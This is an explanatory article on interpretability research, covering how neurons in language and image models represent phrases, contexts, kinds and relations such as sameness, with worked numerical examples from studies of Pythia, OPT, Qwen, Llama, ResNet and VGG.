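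However, this measurement has another possible explanation. A neuron that detects only "social security" could have a weight of 1 for "social" as the previous word, a weight of 1 for "security" as the current word, and a bias of −1. Without that bias, it would also fire for "social media". If early layers mostly join tokens, their neurons need negative biases even if each one handles a single phrase. The weights are therefore weak evidence on their own, though they support the evidence from "social security".

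Pythia's feed-forward blocks run alongside attention instead of after it, so the one in the first layer receives only the current token and can't detect phrases. Gurnee and colleagues' examples from the one-billion-weight model come from the next three layers.

### Neurons for a whole context

In the middle layers, the same researchers found neurons that do seem to specialise in one concept. They probed for the context of a passage, such as its language, and found one neuron that fires on French text, another on Go code, and another on documents from the US Patent Office. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but the Go neuron fires on it only in Go.

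Contexts are harder than phrases to represent with shared neurons, because a context lasts for many tokens and can occur together with almost any word and with other contexts. If the French neuron also detected twenty phrases, each phrase would produce a false signal of French wherever it appeared. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that avoiding such interference justifies dedicating a whole neuron to one context.

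Fixing one French neuron's output at zero raised the smallest model's average prediction error on French passages by 8% and barely changed its error on other text. In the largest model, the rise was only 0.2%. The largest model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smallest, so it probably has other ways to detect French.

Proving that a neuron responds to only one concept is much harder than finding one that seems to. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and nobody can check every rare phrase. Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of the times it fired. The rest were section headings, which were too rare in the test data to affect the score.

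The order of concepts in language models resembles that in image networks. Early layers detect short local patterns, and middle layers detect properties of a whole passage. But the number of concepts per neuron, which rises with depth in image networks, falls in language models at least as far as the middle layers, where a neuron can respond to one broad concept rather than many simple ones.

The phrases needed about as many neurons in large Pythia models as in small ones. Some other features were concentrated in single neurons only in larger models, while others seemed to split into more specific features. For instance, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

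### Neurons that never fire

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) reports a different pattern in the OPT models, which have between 125 million and 66 billion weights. The study recorded only whether each neuron fired, which is clear-cut in OPT because it uses ReLU. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on a large and varied collection of text. Many of the other early neurons detected particular tokens or short phrases.

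Some of these detectors also removed information from the residual stream, the model's running total, about the token that had triggered them. This would be useful if early layers join tokens into phrases, because once a model has recognised "social security", the separate meaning of "security" is mostly unhelpful.

The dead neurons are hard to reconcile with the claim that early layers are short of space, since a layer with mostly idle neurons isn't using all the room it has. The neurons may have died by accident, because a ReLU neuron that never fires gets no training signal that could revive it. Some may also respond to text too rare to be in the collection. Larger OPT models had more dead neurons and more token detectors, so their early layers were closer to the standard account. OPT and Pythia differ in their non-linearity as well as their training, and it isn't clear which is more typical.

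### Two signs per neuron

In 2023, most researchers would have said that neurons in language models were nearly impossible to interpret in any layer. Cammarata recalls two results that gave this impression. Bricken and colleagues had a rater score neurons in a one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most lenient measure.

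His 2026 essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. The audit counts "poles", which are the positive and negative outputs of a neuron taken separately. This distinction matters in many recent models because their neurons multiply two sums, so one neuron can produce large outputs of either sign. Only the first sum, the gate, goes through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. If the gate is 3, SiLU turns it into about 2.86, so the output is about 5.7 when the second sum is 2 and about −5.7 when it is −2. If the gate is −3, it is nearly closed, and the output is only about −0.28 when the second sum is 2.

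| Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights. The contrast with 2023 is large, but part of it comes from counting poles rather than neurons. A neuron with one job on each pole has two jobs, which may or may not be related. If the poles were independent, about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job on each.

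Cammarata himself warns against treating the 90% as precise. The figure depends on how many weak outputs one counts and on what one accepts as a single job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It also seemed to have unrelated jobs, but most of these turned out to be places where the word "boat" came next. The software had missed this because it only looked at earlier text.

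Another neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then expanded to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata would count this as one neuron expanding to related patterns. A similar path from "prime factors" to "International Coven" is harder to see, so the Pythia neurons are a good challenge for his account. The two phrases might still have a link that no one has noticed, as cats and cars did in the cat-and-car unit.

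The estimate covers the whole model, and Cammarata says that the share with one job varies with depth. If the early layers contained a tenth of the poles, the total could be 90% even if none of those poles had a main job, as long as all the later ones did. The comparison with Bricken and colleagues uses a one-layer model, so the score of 0 may partly reflect how messy first layers are, although that layer also had to do the work of a last one.

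### Small circuits for choosing a verb

Another way to test neurons is to find how few of them can do a particular task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", after which the model should prefer "does" to "do". They measured its preference for the correct form while fixing all but a small set of neurons at their average outputs.

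Suppose the full model prefers "does" by 4 points and has no preference when every neuron is fixed at its average. If it prefers "does" by 3.8 points when all but the chosen neurons are fixed, the set has a faithfulness of 3.8/4, or 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse, fixing the chosen neurons and leaving the rest alone. If the preference then falls to 0.2 points, the chosen set accounts for nearly all of it, and its score on their completeness measure is 0.2/4, or 0.05. A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

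They chose the neurons by comparing pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. For each neuron, they multiplied the change in its output by how strongly that output affects the preference, and kept the neurons with the largest results. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better.

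Earlier comparisons had favoured learned directions over neurons, partly because researchers mistakenly used the output of the whole feed-forward block to represent the neurons. The block's last set of weights mixes the neurons together, and no single entry in the output has a special role, as in the residual stream. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own outputs instead, the sets became about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect then closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoders.

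This shows that one can find a compact explanation of a model's choice without an autoencoder, but not that each neuron in the explanation responds to only one concept. In Pythia, three neurons were enough to detect "social security", but each responded to many other phrases too. The explanations also include neurons from the whole model, so their size doesn't show whether the early neurons are more or less specialised than the rest.

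### Removing the weak outputs

Tigges and colleagues studied a whole model's predictions instead of one choice. The model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts. Most of its feed-forward neurons are in groups called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For every token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs in the chosen experts to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, by 2.9%.

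That increase is small. For example, a model with a loss of 2 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 13.5%, and a loss of 2.058 would lower that to about 12.8%.

The paper also traced which earlier components drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the neuron's firings by these connections. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron that responded to Colorado also had a rare group for tornadoes. The paper accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

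Then they wrote descriptions of neurons with the help of AI agents and tested whether another model could use them. Given a description, the second model could distinguish random text from passages that make the neuron fire, with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text is usually about something else. A harder test was to predict the neuron's strong outputs token by token and replace the real outputs with the predictions. Switching the neuron off does damage, and the predictions repaired 73% of what such a replacement could repair. The descriptions could also be used to write text that excited neurons more than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

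The sparsity figure comes from one model, so the group inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. They allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they have no router and use all their neurons for every token.

| Family of dense models | Weights | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
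|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In every dense family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in the model that Tigges and colleagues had used. The original experiment had left the shared expert, which handles every token, untouched. Including that expert's neurons raises the share of active neurons the model had kept from 7.8% to about 18%. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough.

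The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert that receives mostly tokens about chemistry will have neurons that fire mostly on chemistry. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. The group had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose router bases its choices much less on what the token is.

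These results make it harder to explain a whole prediction by listing neurons, since nobody can inspect 286,000 neurons for each token. They are weaker evidence against the claim that each neuron has one function. If larger models have more specialised neurons, as Cammarata argues, more of them may be relevant to a given token. The much smaller sets for verbs are consistent with these results, because choosing between "do" and "does" is a small part of predicting a token. The group has not yet said what the neurons mean and plans a separate study to test the 90% estimate.

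Neither sparsity result separates early layers from late ones. Tigges and colleagues' 2.9% is the combined effect of removing weak outputs at every depth, and the 23-model comparison gives one total per model. A model could need most of its early neurons and few of its late ones and still have the same total.

### What a neuron adds

A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still have a single effect, because each time it fires, it adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its output, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap therefore studied what neurons add as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about the Gospel writer John. In both cases it promotes the token "John".

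An existing automatic description of when this neuron fires didn't mention John. Someone looking only at the inputs would reasonably have called it polysemantic, although its contribution is easy to state.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Under superposition, a neuron that helps to represent both "social security" and "side effects" should add a list containing something of both, whichever phrase triggered it. They also report that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers, and that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact mostly represent concepts related to it.

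The 1% describes the sampled cases together, so the result may not hold equally at every depth. If it did, it would be hard to reconcile with the Pythia neurons. The John neuron comes from layer 28 of a 32-layer model, where a neuron can promote a word almost directly. Dozens of later components transform what an early neuron adds before it affects the output, so its contribution is much harder to name.

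### The objections of other researchers

Some critics accept most of these measurements but dispute their importance. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the Pythia study, considers Cammarata's work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall understanding, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Chris Potts says the essay doesn't make the underlying problems any easier.

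Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure doesn't contradict the estimate of 90%, because the two measure different things. A person can know that a neuron responds to the Titanic without knowing how the model computes that response or how it uses the result in thousands of different contexts. Labelling most neurons is a start on explaining this, and Cammarata agrees that it isn't a full solution. He also says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Most of the dispute about early layers is over that question.

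A LessWrong user, testingthewaters (2026), asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which texts the results of Tigges and colleagues depend on. A description that works on ordinary text might fail on gibberish, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, or on patterns the model must learn from the prompt. Interpretability is most useful for such unusual inputs, because we can already explain much of what a model does with ordinary ones by reading the prompt. The objection is especially relevant to early neurons. Neuron 111 looked like a "prime factors" neuron on one set of phrases, and its other responses showed up only in a much larger collection.

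### Why early neurons are harder to read

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to name what a neuron adds. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in text, which gives one fixed translation from a layer's numbers into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey explain in *Circuits Updates* (2026) that very noisy values from some positions corrupt the average.

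Averaging can also hide a real effect. If a direction makes "river" more likely by one point in half of all contexts and less likely by one point in the other half, its average effect is zero. This cancellation is likely to be more common in early layers, because more of the network lies between them and the output. Other researchers developed the R-lens, a modified J-lens intended to be more faithful in early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey include that improvement in a further version, which also groups similar positions before averaging and gives less weight to groups that produce poor readings. A low rate of mixed concepts under the original J-lens is therefore less convincing for early neurons than for late ones, because a neuron that mixes concepts will look clean if the lens misses part of the mixture.

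Removing weak outputs has a different problem. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax*, studied a very small group of neurons that separate similar inputs. Removing just these neurons makes a language model collapse. In models with smooth non-linearities, these neurons separate inputs largely through negative sums, especially in early layers.

ReLU would turn all negative sums into zero, but SiLU turns −1 into about −0.27 and −6 into about −0.01. Both outputs are weak, but the difference between them can still carry information. In the experiment of Tigges and colleagues, discarding weak outputs in every layer did little damage overall, so most of them can't have been essential. But the shared expert, which processes every token in both early and late layers, kept all its outputs, even the weak ones.

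## Concepts defined by membership of a kind

The concept "animal" is defined by its members, such as dogs, cats and jellyfish, rather than by parts. A picture of a car contains parts such as its wheels and windows, but a picture of an animal need not contain more than one member.

A network could still build "animal" out of narrower kinds. A unit with positive weights on a dog unit, a cat unit and so on would fire if any of them did, much as some of InceptionV1's edge units fire whichever side of the edge is dark. Or the network could detect something that most of the animals in its photographs share, without ever distinguishing dogs from cats.

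Some evidence suggests that a network can learn a broad kind without forming a unit for each narrower kind within it. Li, Jia and Wang (2016), in *Automatic Discoveries of Physical and Semantic Concepts via Association Priors*, trained networks on labels for broad classes that contained unlabelled sub-classes. In ordinary networks, the inner units did not come to represent the sub-classes. They did so only when Li and colleagues made the units in a group compete with one another. A combination of units in the ordinary networks might still have separated the sub-classes.

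If later layers represent more abstract things, "animal" should become separable after "dog". But if later layers represent things that take more steps to compute, "animal" could come first, because crude cues may be enough to detect it. For example, an early layer might measure how much of a picture has a fine, irregular texture and how much has long straight edges.

| Picture | Fine texture | Straight edges | Difference |
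|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Cat | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Lorry | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Wardrobe | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |

A threshold of 0 on the difference separates the animals from the artefacts, but no threshold separates the dog from the cat. Telling those two apart would require finer details, such as the shape of the muzzle.

### What each layer can separate

ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database of English that links each noun to more general ones, so that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) noticed that the mistakes of image networks follow this hierarchy, although nobody had trained the networks on it. In more than 98% of the mistakes, the networks confused one natural object with another or one artefact with another.

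Linear probes trained on each layer could separate broad groups of classes in the early layers nearly as well as in the output layer, but they could separate finer groups only in deeper layers. This favours the prediction that broad kinds become separable in earlier layers than finer ones.

Scores for broad groups can be misleading because a classifier can choose the wrong class but still land in the right group. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) divides ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 522 artefacts, 398 animals and 80 others. If wrong answers were random, about 43.7% of them would fall in the right group (0.522² + 0.398² + 0.080²). A layer with only 10% accuracy on classes would then score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.437, or about 49%, on groups, without any separate information about them.

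The fully trained ResNet-50 did much better than this baseline. It identified the class of 79% of pictures and the broad group of 97.7%, compared with 87.6% for random groups of the same sizes. However, probes on its early layers were much less accurate than probes on higher layers for both classes and broad groups, and no intermediate layer matched the higher layers on the broad groups.

This contradicts Alsallakh and colleagues, at least as a general claim about image networks. The disagreement may come partly from differences between the networks studied. Alsallakh's team drew much of their evidence from AlexNet, which has only eight layers and gets 42.6% of classes wrong, so its early layers had a lower standard to match.

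The team also added branches to AlexNet's convolutional layers that had to sort pictures into groups during training, starting with three broad groups at the first layer. The top-5 error, the share of pictures whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses, fell from 19.6% to 13.0%. So separating broad groups in early layers helps, but the researchers imposed that order, and ordinary training might not produce it.

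### Finding the units for "mammal"

Wang, Lee and Qi (2022), in *HINT*, looked for the units that contribute to kinds at different levels, from "canine" up to "animal". For the concept "mammal", the method works as follows:

1. Take photographs of mammals and find the positions in a layer's maps that most affect the network's score for the correct class.
2. Train a linear classifier to distinguish the units' outputs at these positions from their outputs at positions that belong to other concepts or to the background.
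3. Divide the credit for the classifier's answers among the units, using Shapley values.

The Shapley value, from game theory, is a player's average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join a team. Suppose the classifier's confidence is 0.5 with neither of two units, 0.6 with only unit A, 0.5 with only unit B, and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.1 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, so its value is 0.25. B adds nothing on its own, but it adds 0.3 if it joins after A, so it still gets a value of 0.15.

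In VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional layers, the classifier for "mammal" had an F1 score of only 0.04 at the fifth layer and about 0.8 at the fourteenth. This is weaker evidence than it seems that networks represent kinds late, because the classifier judges one position at a time, and a position in an early layer depends on less of the picture. By the rule for receptive fields given earlier, a position in the fifth layer depends on a square 24 pixels wide and one in the fourteenth on a square 188 pixels wide, while the whole picture is usually 224 pixels wide.

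A classifier that covers the whole picture can combine weak evidence from many patches. If each of 100 patches independently indicated the right group 60% of the time, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. Neighbouring patches are not independent, so the real gain is smaller. Wang and colleagues' classifier also had a harder task, since it had to distinguish mammals from birds and reptiles as well as from artefacts. An early layer could therefore separate animals from artefacts fairly well despite their low score for the fifth layer.

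The kinds shared many units. In the fourteenth layer, unit 445 contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and it also contributed to "canine". Every carnivore in the pictures is also an animal, so a unit that detects furry faces would score well for all five kinds even if the network had not learned how they are nested.

Unit 199 contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the bird classifier responded to car wheels. Similarly, Alsallakh's team had found that some units in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) that respond to wheeled vehicles also respond strongly to mammals. They think these units detect a pose that vehicles and mammals share.

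The number of units needed to recognise a kind depends on the network. Wang and colleagues used classifiers for "animal" to locate birds in photographs. In one layer of VGG-16, the best 10% of units correctly located 66.6% of the birds, slightly more than the best 80%. In a ResNet-50 layer, accuracy rose from 60.2% with 10% of the units to 80.2% with 80%, so "animal" was spread over much of that layer.

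### What networks learn first

A network can learn one thing before another without representing it in an earlier layer. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) explain why networks learn broad distinctions first. Their network receives the name of an item and predicts its properties. It has one hidden layer and no non-linearity, which makes the mathematics solvable. The table below is a version of their example.

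| Item | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each distinction among the items has a strength, *s*, which measures how much of the table it explains. For animals against plants, each animal has a weight of ½ and each plant −½, and each column's total is the sum of its weighted entries. The total is 1 for "moves", −1 for "has roots", 0 for "grows", and ½ or −½ for each of the other four properties. The strength is the square root of the sum of the squares of these totals, √3 or about 1.73. The distinction between canary and salmon involves only two items and two properties, and its strength is 1.

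The time the network takes to learn a distinction is approximately

*t* = (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε)

where ε is the small strength it has at the start and τ sets the unit of time. In a shallow network, with no hidden layer, the time is τ ln(*s*/ε). With τ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the times are:

| What the network learns | Strength | With a hidden layer | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
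| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The hidden layer matters because it gives the network two sets of weights, and each learns at a rate that depends on the size of the other. Both start small, so learning is slow at first and then speeds up, and it speeds up sooner for strong distinctions.

The network therefore makes a temporary mistake. Once it has learned to distinguish animals from plants but not yet birds from fish, its estimate of whether a salmon flies is ½, because one of the two animals does. The estimate later falls back to 0. Saxe and colleagues compare this to young children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

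Real image networks also learn broad kinds first. Malashin and colleagues measured how many passes through the training photographs a ResNet-50 needed to reach 95% of its best accuracy. It needed 6 for the three broad groups and 64 for random groups of the same sizes. Dividing the animals into 18 narrower kinds raised the number to 48, compared with 114 for random groups.

Alsallakh and colleagues observed that early layers settle sooner in training than late ones. This could explain why networks learn broad kinds first, if the early layers were responsible for those kinds. Malashin and colleagues tested this by comparing the distances between classes in each layer with their distances in WordNet. The match improved quickly in the first five training passes, but it was always better in the top layers, where the correlation reached 0.6. In that network, broad kinds appear early in training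 but most clearly in the late layers.

### Texture or kind

Even when an early layer separates animals from artefacts, it may be tracking texture. In the earlier table of textures and edges, a fur coat with a texture of 0.8 and straight edges of 0.1 would count as an animal, and a smooth beetle with a texture of 0.1 and straight edges of 0.2 would count as an artefact. Few ImageNet photographs show such exceptions, so a classifier that used only texture could still score well.

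Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, who reported the early separation of broad groups during training, suggest in *Understanding the Error Structure as a Key to Regularize Convolutional Neural Networks* that it comes from low-level features such as straight edges and patterned texture. They infer this from how quickly such features develop, so it is a plausible but untested guess.

If networks first recognised broad kinds by their rough outlines, accuracy on those kinds should depend less on fine detail early in training. In one of Malashin's experiments, it didn't. This counts against blurry outlines as the main cue but is compatible with networks relying on texture, which consists largely of fine detail.

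Colour also matters for some kinds. When Alsallakh and colleagues converted photographs to greyscale, GoogLeNet's precision for fruit as a group fell by 60% and for vegetables by 43%. These figures are for the network's final answers, so reliance on superficial cues is not limited to early layers. The team also found that background helped the network identify groups such as fish.

An image classifier has little besides appearance from which to learn the concept "animal", because its labels include "beetle" and "spaniel" but don't identify both as animals. Members of different kinds, such as birds and aeroplanes, can look alike. In *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks*, Garau, Bisagno and colleagues (2022) built a network to represent both parts and kinds, and it placed birds and aeroplanes at the edges of the animal and vehicle groups.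 A late layer can still detect animals better than a texture detector can if it combines enough cues to group beetles with spaniels and exclude fur coats.

Malashin and colleagues compared kinds with random groups, but random groups share neither a kind nor a texture, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two a layer separates. A better control would be groups based on looks, such as furry things of every kind. If an early layer separated furry from smooth things better than animals from artefacts, and a late layer did the reverse, kinds would emerge with depth even though "animal" had seemed separable from the start.

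### Kinds as directions in language models

A language model can learn about kinds, such as beetles and spaniels, purely from how people use words. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) estimates directions for 957 WordNet concepts from the unembedding vectors of Google's Gemma model. Each token has one of these vectors, a list of numbers that the model uses to score that token as a candidate for the next one.

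Researchers have found that the direction for a kind tends to be at right angles to the step from that kind to a narrower one. For example, "animal" might be (3, 0), "bird" (3, 2) and "fish" (3, −2). The step from animal to bird is (0, 2), which is at right angles to (3, 0). Moving from bird to fish changes only the second number, so the model can switch between them without weakening its representation of "animal".

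Critics object that this pattern is too easy to find. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the same right angles appear practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't. As a simplified example of how this could happen, suppose a kind's vector is the average of its members' vectors, and someone invents a kind whose only members are "bird" at (1, 0) and "teapot" at (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), and the step from the average to "bird" is (0.5, −0.5), which is at right angles to the average. The same is true of any two vectors of equal length, whether or not the kind makes sense.

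Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the geometry is real but propose a simpler cause. Words that are close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. On the curve they fitted, "bird" appears near "animal", one step away in WordNet, about 1.8 times as often as chance would predict. The ratio falls to about 1.18 for "bird" and "fish", which are two steps apart, and to about 1.01 for "bird" and "tree", which are four steps apart.

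They proved that these frequencies alone arrange word vectors from coarse to fine. All the words share the strongest pattern, the next separates plants from animals, and weaker ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Saxe and colleagues' network learned its distinctions in the same order, for a similar reason. The prediction held for Gemma's unembedding vectors and for word2vec, a much simpler method without a deep stack of layers. Vectors built only from the fitted curve also approximately reproduced Park's right angles.

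So the right angles are not evidence that Gemma has a special mechanism for kinds, although the model may still use them. Nava and Wyart also cite two studies from 2026, by Sakata and colleagues and by Orhan and colleagues, in which linear transformations recovered more general concepts or WordNet distances from language models' activations.

Gemma represents the tokens it receives with the same vectors it uses for unembedding in its last step. For a word with one clear meaning, a good deal of information about its kind is therefore available before the first layer computes anything. Nava and Wyart left out ambiguous words such as "bat", which has a single vector for both the animal and the piece of sports equipment. The right kind for such a word can't become separable until attention brings in information from the surrounding words.

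## Concepts defined by a relation between things

Unlike members of many kinds, examples of sameness need not look alike. Two pairs of matching socks, for instance, may have no colour in common. Quanta Magazine (2021) quotes the machine-learning researcher Matthew Ricci, who thought sameness a good test for image networks because it "has nothing to do with its features", meaning the image's features. Sameness is therefore a hard case for the account in which later units add up the outputs of part detectors, and adding up those outputs is provably not enough to detect it.

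### A proof in four lines

Suppose a picture shows a left sock and a right sock, each red or blue. Four early units detect red on the left, blue on the left, red on the right and blue on the right, and each outputs 1 or 0. A later unit multiplies these outputs by the weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the sum should exceed a threshold *t* only when the socks match.

1. Two red socks and two blue socks must both exceed the threshold, so *a* + *c* > *t* and *b* + *d* > *t*.
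2. Adding these gives *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* > 2*t*.
3. Red with blue and blue with red must not exceed it, so *a* + *d* ≤ *t* and *b* + *c* ≤ *t*.
4. Adding these gives *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* ≤ 2*t*, which contradicts line 2.

Adding more part detectors doesn't help. However many units respond to the left sock, their weighted outputs add up to one number when the sock is red and another when it is blue, and those two numbers can replace *a* and *b*. The same is true of the right sock. So sameness is not linearly separable in any layer where each unit depends on only one of the two things.

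The early layers of a convolutional network therefore can't detect such a relation when the things are far enough apart. With three-by-three windows that move one pixel at a time and a gap of 50 pixels between the socks, no neuron before the 26th layer has a receptive field that reaches both socks. Networks that move their windows in larger steps need fewer layers.

### What another layer adds

An intermediate layer can compare the socks. If red has the value 1 and blue has the value 0, two units can each subtract one sock's value from the other's.

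| Left | Right | ReLU(left − right) | ReLU(right − left) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | Blue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red | Blue | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue | Red | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sum is below 0.5 only when the socks match, though neither unit detects a sock. The vertical-edge unit from the small network works similarly, by subtracting the brightness of its left column from that of its right column. An early unit can therefore represent a relation, but only between the brightness of neighbouring pixels in fixed places.

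Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, build a similar network by hand for items that consist of long lists of numbers. It has four hidden units and no biases. If *L* and *R* are the totals of the two lists, the network computes

|*L* + *R*| − ρ|*L* − *R*|

with two units for each absolute value, and answers "same" if the result is positive. When the items match, the subtracted term vanishes. When they differ, ρ has to be large enough to outweigh the first term. For totals of 3 and 2, the result is 1 if ρ is 4, which is the wrong answer, and −5 if ρ is 10. For random pairs of different items, the share the network gets right is (2/π) arctan ρ, which is 50% when ρ is 1, 94% when it is 10 and 99.4% when it is 100.

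### Memorising pairs

A network could also have one hidden unit for two red socks, another for two blue socks, and so on. It would classify every pair in its training data correctly but couldn't classify two green socks if that pair wasn't in the data. Because a network can memorise pairs without having the concept, the usual test uses things that were absent from training.

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) proves that a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of layers in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer, fails such a test however long it trains. Some weights would pass the test, but ordinary training doesn't find them. The proof relies on the network having no consistent way to distinguish between symbols that weren't in its training data. However, *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) trained perceptrons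 on half of a set of symbols and tested them on pairs from the other half. They were nearly always right when the whole set had more than about 4,096 symbols.

The format of the input may explain the disagreement. If each symbol has its own input, training never adjusts the weights on the inputs for unseen symbols. If each symbol is instead a list of numbers fed into the same inputs, as in Tong and Pehlevan's experiments, weights learned from some symbols also apply to new ones.

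Tong and Pehlevan also varied how much the hidden units change during training. When the units changed a lot, they learned to compare the two items. Their weights on the two became nearly equal or nearly opposite, as in the hand-built network, and a few training symbols were enough. When the units stayed close to their random starting weights, the network could still learn the judgement, but it needed far more symbols, and longer lists made the task harder.

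### Convolutional networks that strain

In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained nine small convolutional networks on each of 23 visual puzzles, with a million training pictures per puzzle. The networks learned many of the puzzles about position, such as whether shapes touch. They did worse on every puzzle about sameness, and on some they did little better than guessing. People had needed about six examples to learn the puzzle that was hardest for the networks.

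Kim and colleagues made one set of pictures for both kinds of question, because the earlier pictures differed from puzzle to puzzle. Each picture had two small random patterns of pixels. One network had to judge whether the patterns were identical, and another whether they were side by side or one above the other. The researchers used 20 million pictures and ten training runs for each setting. Every run learned to judge position almost at once, but more than half the runs never did better than chance at judging sameness when the picture was wider than 60 pixels.

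Larger patterns caused no such trouble, even though there are 512 possible patterns three pixels wide and about 563 trillion seven pixels wide, so the networks can't have been memorising patterns. Widening the picture from 30 to 180 pixels multiplies the possible offsets between two four-pixel patterns by about 46. Kim and colleagues suggest that the networks learn "subtraction templates", filters with a positive region and a negative region that cancel out when both contain the same pattern. Each template works for one offset, so a larger picture requires more of them.

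A subtraction template is like an edge unit, but larger. It represents the relation for any pattern, including new ones, but only in one arrangement. Kim and colleagues inferred the templates from how difficult each setting was for the networks, not from the weights, so their existence remains a hypothesis.

The researchers also built a "Siamese" network, which sends each pattern through its own copy of the convolutional layers before comparing the results. It learned sameness within 5 million pictures at every picture size. The researchers had separated the patterns for it, which suggests that a network can easily compare things once they have been separated.

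### New kinds of picture

Feedforward networks can learn sameness, at least for familiar kinds of picture, although *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* points out that others had cited these results as showing that such networks can't learn it at all. *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?* (Puebla and Bowers, 2022) reports that pretrained ResNet-50 networks, after further training on 28,000 pictures of paired outlines, did very well on new outlines of the same type.

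They then tested the networks on nine other kinds of picture. The score is the probability that a random "same" picture gets a higher output than a random "different" one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best version scored above 0.9 on the original kind and at least 0.8 on polygons and open shapes, but 0.7 or less on coloured outlines, filled shapes, arrows, and "lines" made of two joined open squares.

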